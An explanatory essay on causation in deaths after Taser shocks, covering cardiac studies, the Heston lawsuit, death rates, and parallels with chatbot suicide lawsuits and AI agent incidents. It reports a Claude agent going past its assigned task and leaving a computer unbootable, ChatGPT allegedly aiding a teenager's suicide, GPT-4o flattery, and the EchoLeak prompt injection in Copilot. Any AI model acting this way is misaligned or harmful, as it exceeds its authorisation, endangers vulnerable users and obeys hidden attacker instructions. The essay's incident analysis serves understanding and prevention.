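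A fuller rebuttal appeared beside Zipes's second article in 2014. The company funded the work, all four authors had been expert witnesses for the company, and one sat on its board. They scored Zipes's eight cases and four others on seven criteria, such as whether the person kept breathing and how close the darts were to the heart. A score of +7 meant the Taser had probably caused the cardiac arrest, and −7 meant it probably had not. None of the 12 cases scored above −1.

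Two of the scoring system's criteria are open to question. A case lost a point if the person had significant heart disease, although Zipes argued that disease makes the heart more vulnerable to the current. Another criterion required a dart within 8 mm of the heart, a limit Zipes traced to an experiment on five anaesthetised pigs. He noted that capture in people had occurred at greater distances, but capture is not fibrillation.

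The rebuttal was stronger on individual cases. In one, microscopic examination of a dart and a broken wire found no sign that current had passed through them, which suggests that the man was never shocked. In another, Zipes saw a dying man gasping in a police video. The company's experts watched the same video and counted 14 breaths a minute until about 13 minutes after the shock, too regular and too long for someone whose heart had stopped.

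Even without those two cases, Zipes needed only one genuine example to show that a Taser can stop a human heart. An editorial published with the 2012 article considered the evidence for cause and effect credible in at least two of his cases. Probably the fairest summary of the medical evidence is in *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)* (Ackmann and Steven, 2024), a review by cardiologists in Cologne, which describes the weapons as having a good overall safety profile but, in rare cases, life-threatening effects.

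### Years of field use

Defenders of the Taser reply that field use is a better test than any laboratory. Police had used the weapons about three million times by 2014, on many people who were ill or intoxicated, and doctors had published only 12 reports suggesting a link with cardiac arrest. They argue that someone would have noticed if shocks often stopped the heart.

The heart rhythms recorded after people collapsed are good evidence against a high risk of direct electrocution. Zipes cites a study of 200 sudden deaths after Taser use. Of the 56 people who collapsed within 15 minutes and had a recorded heart rhythm, only four were in fibrillation. Fibrillation can fade into a flat line before help arrives, but by Zipes's own figures the chance of this is only about 35% after 15 minutes. If direct electrocution had caused most of the deaths, many more of the 56 should have been in fibrillation.

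This evidence is much weaker against a low risk. The 12 reports count only cases that a doctor investigated and wrote up. Systematic field studies avoid this problem but are small. The three largest that Zipes discusses together cover about 2,700 uses. If one use in 10,000 were fatal, a sample that size would have a 76% chance of including no such death.

These studies also depended on someone's judgment of what caused each death. One study recorded two deaths in 1,201 uses and attributed neither to the weapon, citing cocaine, heart abnormalities and prolonged fighting, among other factors. Those explanations may be right, but if investigators rule out the Taser whenever another cause is present, field studies will always report few Taser deaths among the people most at risk. Many shocks also land far from the heart, so the death rate across all uses may understate the risk of a shock to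 the chest.

### AI evaluations and real conversations

Before releasing a chatbot, a company typically sends it a set of test messages and scores the replies. Many of these tests use a single message or a short exchange, so good scores on them are evidence about short exchanges, just as the volunteer studies were evidence about short shocks.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit in August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but offer a harmful answer many messages later. The chatbot in the invented suicide case failed in the same way, and it would have passed a test that ended after the man's first mention of suicide.

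OpenAI published test results that October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 was 91% compliant with the behavior the company wanted, and the previous version was 77% compliant. In a separate set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable.

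This is better than testing only easy cases, and closer to testing a Taser on volunteers who are drunk and exhausted. But OpenAI designed the tests, chose the conversations and defined a good answer. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also didn't measure what happened to people who read the model's replies, since only the replies were scored.

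A randomised trial shows how much a chatbot's performance when tested alone can differ from its performance when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

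Part of the problem was that users left out important details or did not act on correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated users, but the results did not predict how real people would do. The human participants were only imagining an illness, so the trial can't show how distressed people would have done. The chatbots were also older models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

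AI companies have an advantage over Taser researchers, who could not ethically give volunteers cocaine and shock them repeatedly in the chest. A company can run thousands of long conversations with a simulated suicidal user without endangering anyone, so it has less excuse for testing only short ones. But if simulated users behave differently from real ones, even a thorough test before release could miss failures that appear only when people in distress use the chatbot.

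## Harm with several causes

A death after a Taser shock can have more than one cause, and a simple model from epidemiology shows why proving one cause does not disprove another. In disputes over these deaths, the manufacturer usually blames a drug the person had taken, the family blames the shock, and both tend to assume that only one can be right. Chatbot companies and bereaved families now have much the same argument about suicide, with the company blaming depression and the family blaming the chatbot.

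### Component causes

Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, published the model in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a particular case as something that came before it and without which the case would have happened later or not at all. A *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable, but would not do so if any one were missing. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*.

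A broken hip can have several causes. For example, someone injures their head, which permanently affects their balance, and years later they break a hip falling on an icy path that has no handrail. The old injury, the ice and the missing handrail can all be component causes of the fracture. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented it.

Jerry Pickens died after a Taser shock made him fall and hit his head on a cement path. The shock and the cement probably caused his death together. He would not have fallen without the shock, and he might have survived a fall onto grass, so it makes no sense to assign a percentage of his death to the cement.

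Most component causes are neither necessary nor sufficient. Many people die suddenly without a Taser shock, for example, and nearly everyone who receives one survives. Rothman and Greenland point out that removing such a cause prevents the cases that depend on it, even if nobody has identified the other components.

Which cause people notice depends on what varies around them. Rothman and Greenland describe chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one of them and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, varies the feed, and concludes that diet is the cause.

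When a methamphetamine user dies after a Taser shock, a police trainer who has watched hundreds of healthy recruits get up after being shocked may suspect the drug, while an emergency doctor who has treated hundreds of methamphetamine users may suspect the shock. Perhaps neither has seen many people with the drug and the shock together.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers knew how often people died suddenly during an arrest, depending on whether they had taken a certain drug and whether officers shocked them with a Taser. Suppose also that the groups were otherwise alike. The figures below are invented.

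| Deaths per 100,000 people | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1 | 2 |
| Drug | 3 | 10 |

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people exposed to both the drug and the shock, 10 die. Without the shock, 3 would have died, so removing it prevents 7 of the 10 deaths, or 70%. Without the drug, 2 would have died, so removing it prevents 8, or 80%. The two shares add up to 150%.

The two shares can correctly add up to more than 100%. In the simplest breakdown of the 10 deaths, one would have happened anyway, one needed the shock but not the drug, two needed the drug but not the shock, and six needed both. Those six count towards both shares because removing either factor would have prevented them. Removing both factors would therefore prevent 9 deaths, rather than the 15 you get by adding the deaths attributed to each.

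So the drug caused 80% of these deaths, but it doesn't follow that the shock caused at most 20%. Rothman and Greenland describe scientists making this mistake about cancer. An unpublished paper from the 1970s attributed as much as 40% of cancer to people's jobs. Critics added up the shares due to other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The 40% may well have been too high, but subtraction couldn't show that, because one person's cancer can depend on both their job and smoking.

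The shares sum to more than 100% only because each factor increases the other's effect. If their effects simply added up, the risk with both would be 4 per 100,000, made up of 1 from the background, 1 from the shock and 2 from the drug. Removing the shock would then prevent 25% of the deaths, removing the drug would prevent 50%, and the remaining 25% would happen anyway.

Officials' wording doesn't always distinguish these possibilities. A 2026 letter from the San Diego County District Attorney about a man who died after officers restrained him face down includes the opinion that the stress of restraint "would be additive" to his heart disease, cocaine and alcohol. But the letter also calls him a "susceptible individual", which suggests that restraint was more dangerous for him than for other people. That would be an interaction, as in the table, rather than simple addition.

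Volunteer studies compare only people in the top row, where the shock adds one death per 100,000, and nobody could predict the 10 from that difference. Axon's guidance also covers only the top row. As *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* summarises it, the guidance suggests that a shock of a few seconds is safe for healthy people who are not under the influence of drugs.

### Legal tests of causation

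Under the *but-for* test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This is close to Rothman's definition, and several factors can pass the test for the same death. The test gives an odd result when two factors would each have been enough alone. If a drug dose and a Taser shock would each have stopped a man's heart at the same moment, neither counts as a but-for cause of his death.

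Partly for that reason, some courts ask whether the factor was a *substantial factor* in the harm. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases this test gives the same answer as the but-for test.

Many autopsy findings use the looser term *contributing cause*. It fits almost every component cause, because few can produce a harm alone, and it applies to a drug as much as to a Taser shock. A certifier who lists cocaine in Part I of a death certificate and the shocks in Part II is judging their importance, which does not establish that the man would have died without the shocks.

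In a civil case, the evidence usually has to show that each factor was more likely than not a cause. Using only the invented figures, a court could find that both the shock (70%) and the drug (80%) met that standard for a death in the last group. For a sober person, the shock would fall just short because it accounts for exactly half of the deaths.

Even the 70% may be too low for some purposes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) cites an argument by Greenland and the statistician James Robins that such figures count *excess* cases and usually miss many others in which the exposure played a part. If a shock kills a man who would have died of heart disease a month later, the shock caused his death that day, but a comparison of deaths over the year would show no difference.

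Finally, a jury may have to divide *fault* between the parties by percentage. The percentages must add up to 100 because they determine who pays what. They measure blame, which is a separate question from causation, and the jury in the best-known Taser case had to decide both.

### Heston v. Taser International

*Zapping Taser* (Baporia, 2008) describes the case of Robert C. Heston, a 40-year-old man addicted to methamphetamine. On 19 February 2005, he attacked his father at the family's home in Salinas, California, and punched holes in the ceiling, claiming that there was a gunman in the attic. Police came, decided that he was breaking no law and left. When they returned after a second call, he threw a lamp towards them and five officers fired Tasers at him.

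His family counted 25 shocks in 74 seconds, and he was lying face down for much of that time. Twenty-five standard shocks in a row would last 125 seconds, so if the count is right, some must have overlapped or ended early. His heart stopped for at least 13 minutes, and he died the next day when doctors disconnected life support. The medical examiner attributed the cardiac arrest to an "agitated state associated with methamphetamine intoxication and applications of Taser". ABA Journal's *Taser Held Liable for First Time in Death Case* also lists heart problems as a cause.

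The company told the court that methamphetamine had brought on excited delirium, and it had ten expert reports supporting this. The family's cardiologist, Mark Myers, blamed the acid that muscles release during long contractions. He argued that not everyone on methamphetamine dies, and that if the shocks had no effect, Heston would have died even if the police had waited outside for five or ten minutes. Douglas Klint, the company's general counsel, complained that plaintiffs in such cases confuse the timing of a shock with its effect.

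Each side had a reasonable point, but neither ruled out the other's cause. Most methamphetamine users survive, and so do most people who receive a shock. The timing suggested the shocks were a cause, as Myers said, but Heston was also at the height of a violent episode.

In June 2008 the jury found against the company. Until then, 70 lawsuits against it had been dismissed or settled. According to a later order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2009), the jury found that the company's failure to warn about prolonged shocks was a substantial factor in the officers' decision to give one. It also found that this shock made Heston's blood acidic enough to stop his heart, which killed him. The family's lawyers said the company had first warned about long exposures a month before his death, on slide 108 of a 174-slide presentation.

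The jury then put 85% of the responsibility on Heston and 15% on the company. These percentages divide the blame for his death and don't measure how much the drug contributed to it, since the jury had already found that the prolonged shock led to the cardiac arrest. A man who takes methamphetamine, attacks his father and fights the police can deserve most of the blame for what follows, even if he would have survived a shorter shock.

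Very little of the award survived:

| Award | Original amount | After the appeal | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful death damages | $1 million | $150,000 | Matches the company's 15% share |
| Compensation to Heston's estate | About $21,000 | Nothing | No evidence of a financial loss before he died |
| Punitive damages | $5.2 million | Nothing | The company did not know of the risk; state law bars such damages in wrongful death claims |
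| Legal fees | $1.4 million | Nothing | The family had enough reason to sue without them |

The trial judge, James Ware, threw out the punitive damages in October 2008. According to *District Court Tosses $5.2 Million Punitive Damages Award Against TASER* (2008), a note by Horvitz & Levy, the law firm that later handled the company's appeal, he rejected the estate's $200,000 because the jury had found that the company neither knew it was creating a risk nor consciously disregarded one. He rejected the rest, which had gone to Heston's parents, because California law does not allow punitive damages for wrongful death.

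In *Heston v. TASER International, Inc* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision as it applied to the estate and removed the fees and the estate's compensation. The court noted that the company had tried, "albeit insufficiently", to warn its customers, which might be negligence but was not wilful misconduct. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Heston v. Taser*, the company remained liable for $150,000 of the original $7,644,127.

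In a nonprecedential ruling, the appeals court left the finding on causation in place without fully testing it. The company argued that the judge had misstated California law on causation, but its lawyers had not objected properly at trial, so the court refused to consider the point. The court did approve the "more likely than not" standard of proof, and it accepted that the studies behind the family's expert evidence were close enough to Heston's situation for a jury to hear that evidence.

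In another case in the same court, however, the manufacturer won without a trial. Michael Rosa, 38, died in 2004 after police shocked him repeatedly. According to the summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Rosa v. TASER Int'l, Inc* (2012), the autopsy listed "Taser application and arrest by police" as contributing conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Taser lawsuit dismissal is upheld on appeal* (2012) reported that the judges agreed the company had no reason in 2004 to warn police about acidosis. Anyone who used court defeats to count Taser deaths would therefore miss Rosa's, even though the autopsy attributed it partly to the Taser.

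### The death of Eric Baker

Medical examiners still have to describe such combinations of causes. On 4 April 2026, police in Mesa, Arizona, tried to stop Eric Baker, 52, because his bicycle had no front light. *Medical Examiner Rules Eric Baker's Death a Homicide* (2026), from the local website The Phoenix Focal, says that he rode away and fell onto concrete, and that officers then punched him and used Tasers while they struggled for nearly 90 seconds to handcuff him.

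The ruling took months. In July, the man's family was still waiting for the medical examiner's report (McDowell, 2026, *Family seeks answers after Mesa police custody death; autopsy report still pending*). The homicide ruling became public at the start of October (McDowell, 2026, *Mesa man's death in police custody ruled homicide, medical examiner says*), and the report followed on 20 November (McDowell, 2026, *Medical examiner rules Mesa man's death in police custody a homicide*). In between, prosecutors decided not to charge the officers.

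The most detailed account of the findings is The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Police Custody Death Ruled Homicide; Family Files $2 Million Claim* (2026). It gives the cause of death as "acute physiologic stress" from the chase and struggle, along with blunt force trauma, a heart condition, fentanyl and methamphetamine. The autopsy also found a fractured skull, broken ribs and at least 12 Taser puncture wounds. Wirtz's *Mesa Police custody death ruled homicide* (2026) reports the same injuries.

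It is unclear from that account whether Baker's death is Taser-attributed. The punctures appear among his injuries, but the website's list of causes does not mention the Taser separately. The examiner may have included the shocks in the "struggle" that caused the stress, and so blamed them without naming them. The punctures also do not show how many shocks he received, because some models fire two darts per shot and the newest fires them one at a time.

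The ruling avoids choosing between the police and the drugs as the cause. It describes a man with a bad heart and two drugs in his blood who could not survive the strain of the chase and struggle, which fits Rothman's model. It doesn't address what would have happened if the officers had used only their hands, or only Tasers, or had let him ride home. His daughters' $2 million claim against the city may depend on those questions.

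Another Arizona examiner listed similar causes but classified the manner of death differently. David Torres, 42, died after Pima County deputies stunned and handcuffed him. The autopsy report, obtained by the Arizona Daily Star, attributed his death to a combination of methamphetamine, an enlarged heart, obesity and "physical altercations with restraint", and listed the manner as undetermined. A count of homicides alone would include Baker and omit Torres, though officials listed physical force as a cause of both deaths.

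### Chatbots and suicide

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam killed himself at 16. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs, and offered to help with a suicide note. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

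In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are like the drug in Heston's blood. They make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they don't show that he would have. If the drug in the invented table were depression and the shock were months of harmful replies, depression would account for 80% of the deaths in the last group, and a chatbot that never gave such replies would still have prevented 70% of them. If the replies are more dangerous to people who are already ill, a history of illness is a reason to suspect the chatbot more.

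The safety messages are better evidence for the company, because they could have saved lives. Suppose that among a large group of depressed users, a chatbot's crisis referrals prevent two suicides and its harmful replies cause three. A study comparing these users with similar people who had no chatbot would find only one extra death. The company could truthfully say its product had saved two people, but the harmful replies would still have caused three deaths. A court judging a single death would need to compare what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had given the referrals without the harmful replies.

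Misuse is mainly an argument about fault. If a boy gets around a safeguard and receives advice that helps to kill him, the advice is still a component cause of his death. A jury could find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor and still assign much of the responsibility elsewhere, as the Heston jury did. But a teenager in a suicidal crisis is much harder to blame than a man who attacked his father and the police, so the jury could divide responsibility very differently.

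Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California on 6 November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The misuse defence is weaker in that case because Adams was not using the chatbot. Her son's decision to kill her was an obvious cause of her death, but the chatbot could have been another.

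Suicide cases face an additional legal obstacle. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between someone else's earlier wrong and the death, except in some cases, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The rule reflects a view about responsibility, and a person's decision can still causally depend on what someone told them an hour earlier.

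An early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal suit in Florida over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, so more than one company could have been held liable for the same death. At that stage she had to assume the family's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide that question.

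### Model, deployer and user

AI agents make the causes of harm harder to identify because one company may train the model, another may build the software around it, and a user may give it the task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method that borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. Investigators look for *system factors* in the agent's training and design, *contextual factors* in its task, tools and information, and *cognitive errors* in what it noticed, understood, decided or did. The last term describes visible mistakes and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

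One incident they mention shows how the method works. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find a computer on his network and log in to it. The agent was Anthropic's Claude, running commands through software he had written. He wrote on X that he then walked away and forgot about it. The agent found the computer, then upgraded the operating system and edited the settings that control how the machine starts. Shlegeris returned while it was still working and was amused enough to let it continue, but afterwards the computer would not start.

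| Type of factor | What contributed | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software ran commands without asking for approval | Deployer |
| Contextual | The agent had enough access to alter the operating system | Deployer or user |
| Cognitive | The agent carried on after it had finished the task | Model developer |
| Contextual, at a stretch | Shlegeris saw what it was doing and did not stop it | User |

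Ezell and colleagues mention the incident only briefly, so the table applies their method rather than reporting their findings. The last row fits awkwardly because their categories mostly describe the agent and what it has to work with, not the person supervising it.

Changing any one of these factors would probably have saved the computer, so each accounts for roughly 100% of the damage. *The causal pie model* makes the same point about a lamp, which needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a power grid and a power source, and so has "500% causality". Shlegeris was both deployer and user, and the loss was minor. If he had bought the software from a company, the developer, the deployer and the user could each have truthfully said the damage would not have happened without the other two.

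Several harmless-looking changes can also combine inside one company. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote its explanation that the changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately might not have revealed this, just as separate studies of the drug and the shock would not reveal the 10 deaths in the table. (Adam Raine died two weeks before that update, so it cannot have contributed to his death.)

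The method produces hypotheses that outsiders often can't test. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. The surrounding software failed to filter the email, and the model followed the instructions. But without the agent's logs, researchers can't tell whether the model misidentified the instructions as the user's or correctly identified them as an outsider's and followed them anyway. These two failures would call for different repairs.

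### The case against counting every contributor

One objection to counting every component cause is that nearly everything would then count. Rothman and Greenland accept the premise, arguing that 100% of any disease is environmental and 100% is inherited, since every case needs some of each. By the same reasoning, the causes of Baker's death include his bicycle's missing light and the officers' decision to stop him. If a database recorded every such factor, most of them would be present in most deaths, and a police chief would learn nothing from it about what to change.

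Levine adds that researchers can make a cause look more important by defining it broadly. If they treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, they could attribute 100% of cases to it. In the same way, "contact with police" would account for more deaths than "shocks lasting over 15 seconds", and "use of a chatbot" for more than "replies that encouraged suicide", but the broader categories would lead to less useful advice.

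Levine goes further and argues that dividing causation into shares is meaningless when several causes act together. But she thinks it can be worth asking the narrower question of how much harm a specific intervention would prevent. Answering it doesn't require ranking the causes or listing them all. A police chief considering a limit on repeated shocks needs to know how many deaths the limit would prevent. Whether methamphetamine was also necessary for those deaths doesn't matter unless the chief can prevent the methamphetamine use.

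The intervention has to be specific because something always takes the place of what is removed. In Levine's example, reducing obesity by persuading people to eat better would affect deaths differently from reducing it by widespread liposuction. In the invented table, removing the shock prevents 7 of the 10 deaths only if officers replace it with something harmless, such as waiting. If they wrestled the person to the ground instead, and that raised the number of deaths without a shock from 3 to 6, removing the shock would prevent only 4 deaths. If they used a gun, more people might die than with the shock. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* allows for this by including a set of causes that produces the harm only when the exposure is absent.

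The same applies to chatbots. Shutting a chatbot down, making it refuse to discuss suicide, and having it bring a human into the conversation are different interventions, and shutting it down could harm people who have no one else to talk to. The Raines' claim that ChatGPT's design was defective implies a comparison with a safer chatbot. OpenAI's point about the help ChatGPT offered is more relevant to a comparison with no chatbot, so both sides could be right.

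A count of contributors can still be useful if it records each death once and lists the factors separately. Forty deaths might include 30 involving a drug and 25 involving a prolonged shock, so adding the two figures would count some deaths twice. The factors also need to be specific enough to act on. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. Listing both as "vehicle collision" would hide that they need different repairs.

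Not every factor present in a case is a component cause. In September 2026 a Portland police officer used a Taser on a man who had barricaded himself in a home and was reportedly cutting himself. The man died of stab wounds, according to *Medical examiner finds man Tased by Portland police died from self-inflicted wounds* (Brynelson, 2026). His death followed Taser use, but if he would have died of the wounds just as soon without the shock, the shock was not a component cause.

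Deciding whether a Taser shock caused one person's death means guessing what would have happened without the shock, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate the effect of shocks on deaths in a large group by comparing people who received a shock with similar people who did not. This requires knowing how many people were in each group and how many of them died. The figures of 1, 2, 3 and 10 were invented, so they cannot support such an estimate.

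## Rates and baselines

Turning Reuters's count of 1,005 deaths into a rate requires the number of times police used Tasers. The same count would give a far higher rate over 10,000 uses than over 100 million. The manufacturer publishes an estimate, which in 2017 was over 3 million deployments in 23 years, according to Police1.

### Deaths per use

With 3 million uses, the rate depends mostly on which deaths go on top:

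| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths after Taser use (Reuters) | 1,005 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Taser-attributed deaths, from the rulings Reuters obtained | 153 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Deaths the manufacturer accepts | 24 | 1 in 125,000 |

The highest rate is about forty times the lowest. The middle rate is probably too low because many rulings are missing. It would be 1 in 14,000 using the estimate of 216 attributed deaths, which allows for the missing rulings.

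Nobody outside the company could check the 3 million. Reuters' *Why 'Higher Risk' Human Targets Get Shocked With Tasers* found no national tracking of Taser use. TASER International's *Taser Promotional Guide and Training Information*, from about 2006, estimated 115,000 field uses but cited documented reports of only 11,600, about a tenth of them. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) cites a total of over 2 million discharges, which would raise the first rate in the table to 1 in 2,000.

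Axon's *How safe are TASER weapons?* gives a current figure of 5,618,407 uses by officers worldwide and credits the weapon with saving more than 300,000 people from death or serious injury. The second number appears to be the first multiplied by 5.4%, the share of uses that "clearly prevented" lethal force in a study of 426 uses by Dallas police. If so, the company extrapolated its worldwide estimate from 23 incidents in one city.

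The counts of deaths and uses also cover different places and years. Reuters counted American deaths from 1983 onwards, including 17 from before the company entered the business in 1993. The company's total for uses starts later and probably includes other countries, as its current total does. Dividing American deaths by worldwide uses makes the weapon look safer than it is.

It is also unclear what the company counts as a use. In a British study that Axon cites, officers discharged 18% of the Tasers they drew. If the 3 million uses include times when officers only pointed a Taser at someone, the death rate per shock could be several times higher than the table suggests.

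Researchers can avoid these problems by tracking every Taser use in a few places. The study that recorded two deaths in 1,201 uses did this at six American agencies. Its rate of deaths after use was about 1 in 600, but with so few deaths the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 170 to 1 in 5,000.

Axon cites the same study as evidence that 99.75% of uses caused no serious injury. The other 0.25% is three people, apparently the two survivors with head injuries and the one with severe muscle breakdown listed in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025). The two people who died seem to be counted in the 99.75%, presumably because the medical examiner had ruled out the Taser as a cause.

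Claims about who is most at risk need a denominator too. Reuters found that 643 of 1,028 people who died, or 63%, were drunk or on drugs, and presented this as support for Axon's warning about intoxicated people. The figure supports the warning only if fewer than 63% of all the people police shocked were intoxicated. Intoxicated people were about two and a half times as likely to die as sober people if they made up 40% of those shocked, but less than half as likely if they made up 80%.

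### Comparing police with and without Tasers

Some people would have died during a violent arrest even if the officers had carried no Taser. One way to account for this is to compare deaths per arrest before and after a police force adopts Tasers. The comparison reflects any deaths that Tasers prevent as well as any they cause.

In the first year after California police forces deployed Tasers, sudden deaths rose six-fold, from 0.93 to 5.96 per 100,000 arrests, and deaths from police gunfire doubled, according to UCSF's *First study to test real-world effects of stun gun use raises questions* (2009), a university announcement of the research. Over the next four years, the rate of sudden deaths averaged 1.44, close enough to the starting rate that chance could explain the difference.

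The first-year jump may mean that officers used Tasers badly until they gained experience. But it's hard to see why Tasers would double the number of people shot dead. Perhaps some cities bought Tasers because violence was already rising, or began recording deaths more carefully at the same time.

Defenders of the Taser usually instead compare injuries, which are common enough to measure. MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009) analysed 24,380 uses of force and found that, after adjusting for other factors, the odds of injury to a suspect were 65% lower when officers used a Taser and 69% lower when they used pepper spray. A 2010 study by Taylor and Woods, which Axon also cites, compared four years of records from agencies with Tasers and similar agencies without them. The odds of needing medical attention were 79% lower for suspects and 87% lower for officers in the agencies with Tasers.

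Two more recent studies compare the Taser with specific alternatives. Nielsen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and averaged the injury rates from the better studies. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) used 2,348 incidents from 17 American agencies to predict how often each weapon would put someone in hospital or kill them under the same circumstances.

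| Type of force | Suspects injured (Nielsen and colleagues) | Suspects hospitalised or killed (Petersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 6% | 4% |
| Taser | 27% | 13% |
| Physical force | 31% | Not compared |
| Baton or other impact weapon | 41% | 16% |
| Police dog | 96% | 37% |

The Taser looks safer than a dog and probably safer than a baton, but more dangerous than pepper spray. The figures in the first column are uncertain, because the one for dogs comes from a single study and the one for Tasers depends on whether police record dart punctures as injuries. Ba and Grogger cite research in which Tasers injured 81% of suspects if punctures are counted and 32% if they aren't.

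### What the Taser replaces

Critics reply that officers often use a Taser when they would otherwise have used milder force or none, which can make the weapon look safer than it is. Suppose a police department uses force 100 times a month and injures 30 people. After it buys Tasers, officers also shock 50 people a month whom they would previously have persuaded to comply, and injure five of them. The injury rate falls from 30% to 23%, although five more people are hurt each month.

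Nielsen and colleagues also point out that an agency whose rules let officers use Tasers in low-risk encounters will probably report fewer injuries per use than one that reserves them for armed and violent people, even if the weapon is equally dangerous in both places.

Chicago offers a better test because its police department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers in March 2010, while sergeants had carried them since 2004. Ba and Grogger used records of 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015 to measure how patrol officers' behaviour changed, then subtracted the change among sergeants over the same period. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the new Tasers.

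Injuries to officers fell, but injuries to civilians did not clearly change. Total use of force rose by about 10% at first, though the evidence for this was weak. After the department retrained its officers in late 2012, the estimated change was a 14% decrease, with Tasers replacing both milder and more severe types of force.

The estimate shows a fall because the sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03 reported incidents per 100 officers a month. The patrol officers' rate hardly changed, going from 2.59 before they had Tasers to 2.63 after the retraining. If something else caused the sergeants to use or report more force, the Taser may not have prevented any incidents.

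Ba and Grogger found no significant change in the use of guns, but gun incidents were so rare that the study could not rule out a large fall. Per 100 officers a month, patrol officers had been involved in about 0.05 gun incidents, and their Taser use initially rose by 0.53. Even if the Taser had replaced every gun incident, about nine in ten of the extra uses must have replaced something else or added to the total.

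Other evidence suggests that Tasers sometimes replace guns. Sierra-Arévalo's *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force* draws on observations of and interviews with officers in three city departments, and describes cases in which they used a Taser instead of lethal force. In a training exercise that Ba and Grogger cite, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns against a potentially deadly threat, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. Axon cites a study of a 2016 court ruling that restricted Taser use in several eastern states. After the ruling, police there shot at about three more people a month, while shootings fell in the comparison states.

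The Taser can prevent more deaths than it causes even if, as critics argue, most uses replace something milder than a shooting. Suppose it caused every death in Reuters's count, or 1 in 3,000 uses, and that half the people police shoot die. It would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it replaced one shooting in every 1,500 uses, a share far too small for the Chicago study to detect. But someone whom officers would otherwise have calmed down by talking takes on the Taser's risk without being spared a shooting.

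### Britain's compulsory records

British police have had to record every use of force since April 2017. *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025), published by the Home Office, the interior ministry, counts 812,449 reports in the year to March 2025. Each report covers one officer's use of force on one person. The Home Office's *User guide to Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* explains that the forms separate Tasers that officers discharged from those they only drew, aimed or sparked as a warning.

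Researchers can use these records to answer questions that they can't answer with American ones. For example, officers used Tasers on children under 11 in nine reports that year, but did not discharge a Taser in any of those cases.

They also let officials test the death rates in the first table. Police in England and Wales fired Taser darts nearly 3,250 times in the year to March 2021. At that pace, a rate of 1 in 3,000 would mean about 11 deaths after Taser use in a decade. A rate of 1 in 20,000 would mean one or two, and a rate of 1 in 125,000 would most likely mean none. With so few deaths, officials could investigate each one thoroughly and also learn which rate was closest.

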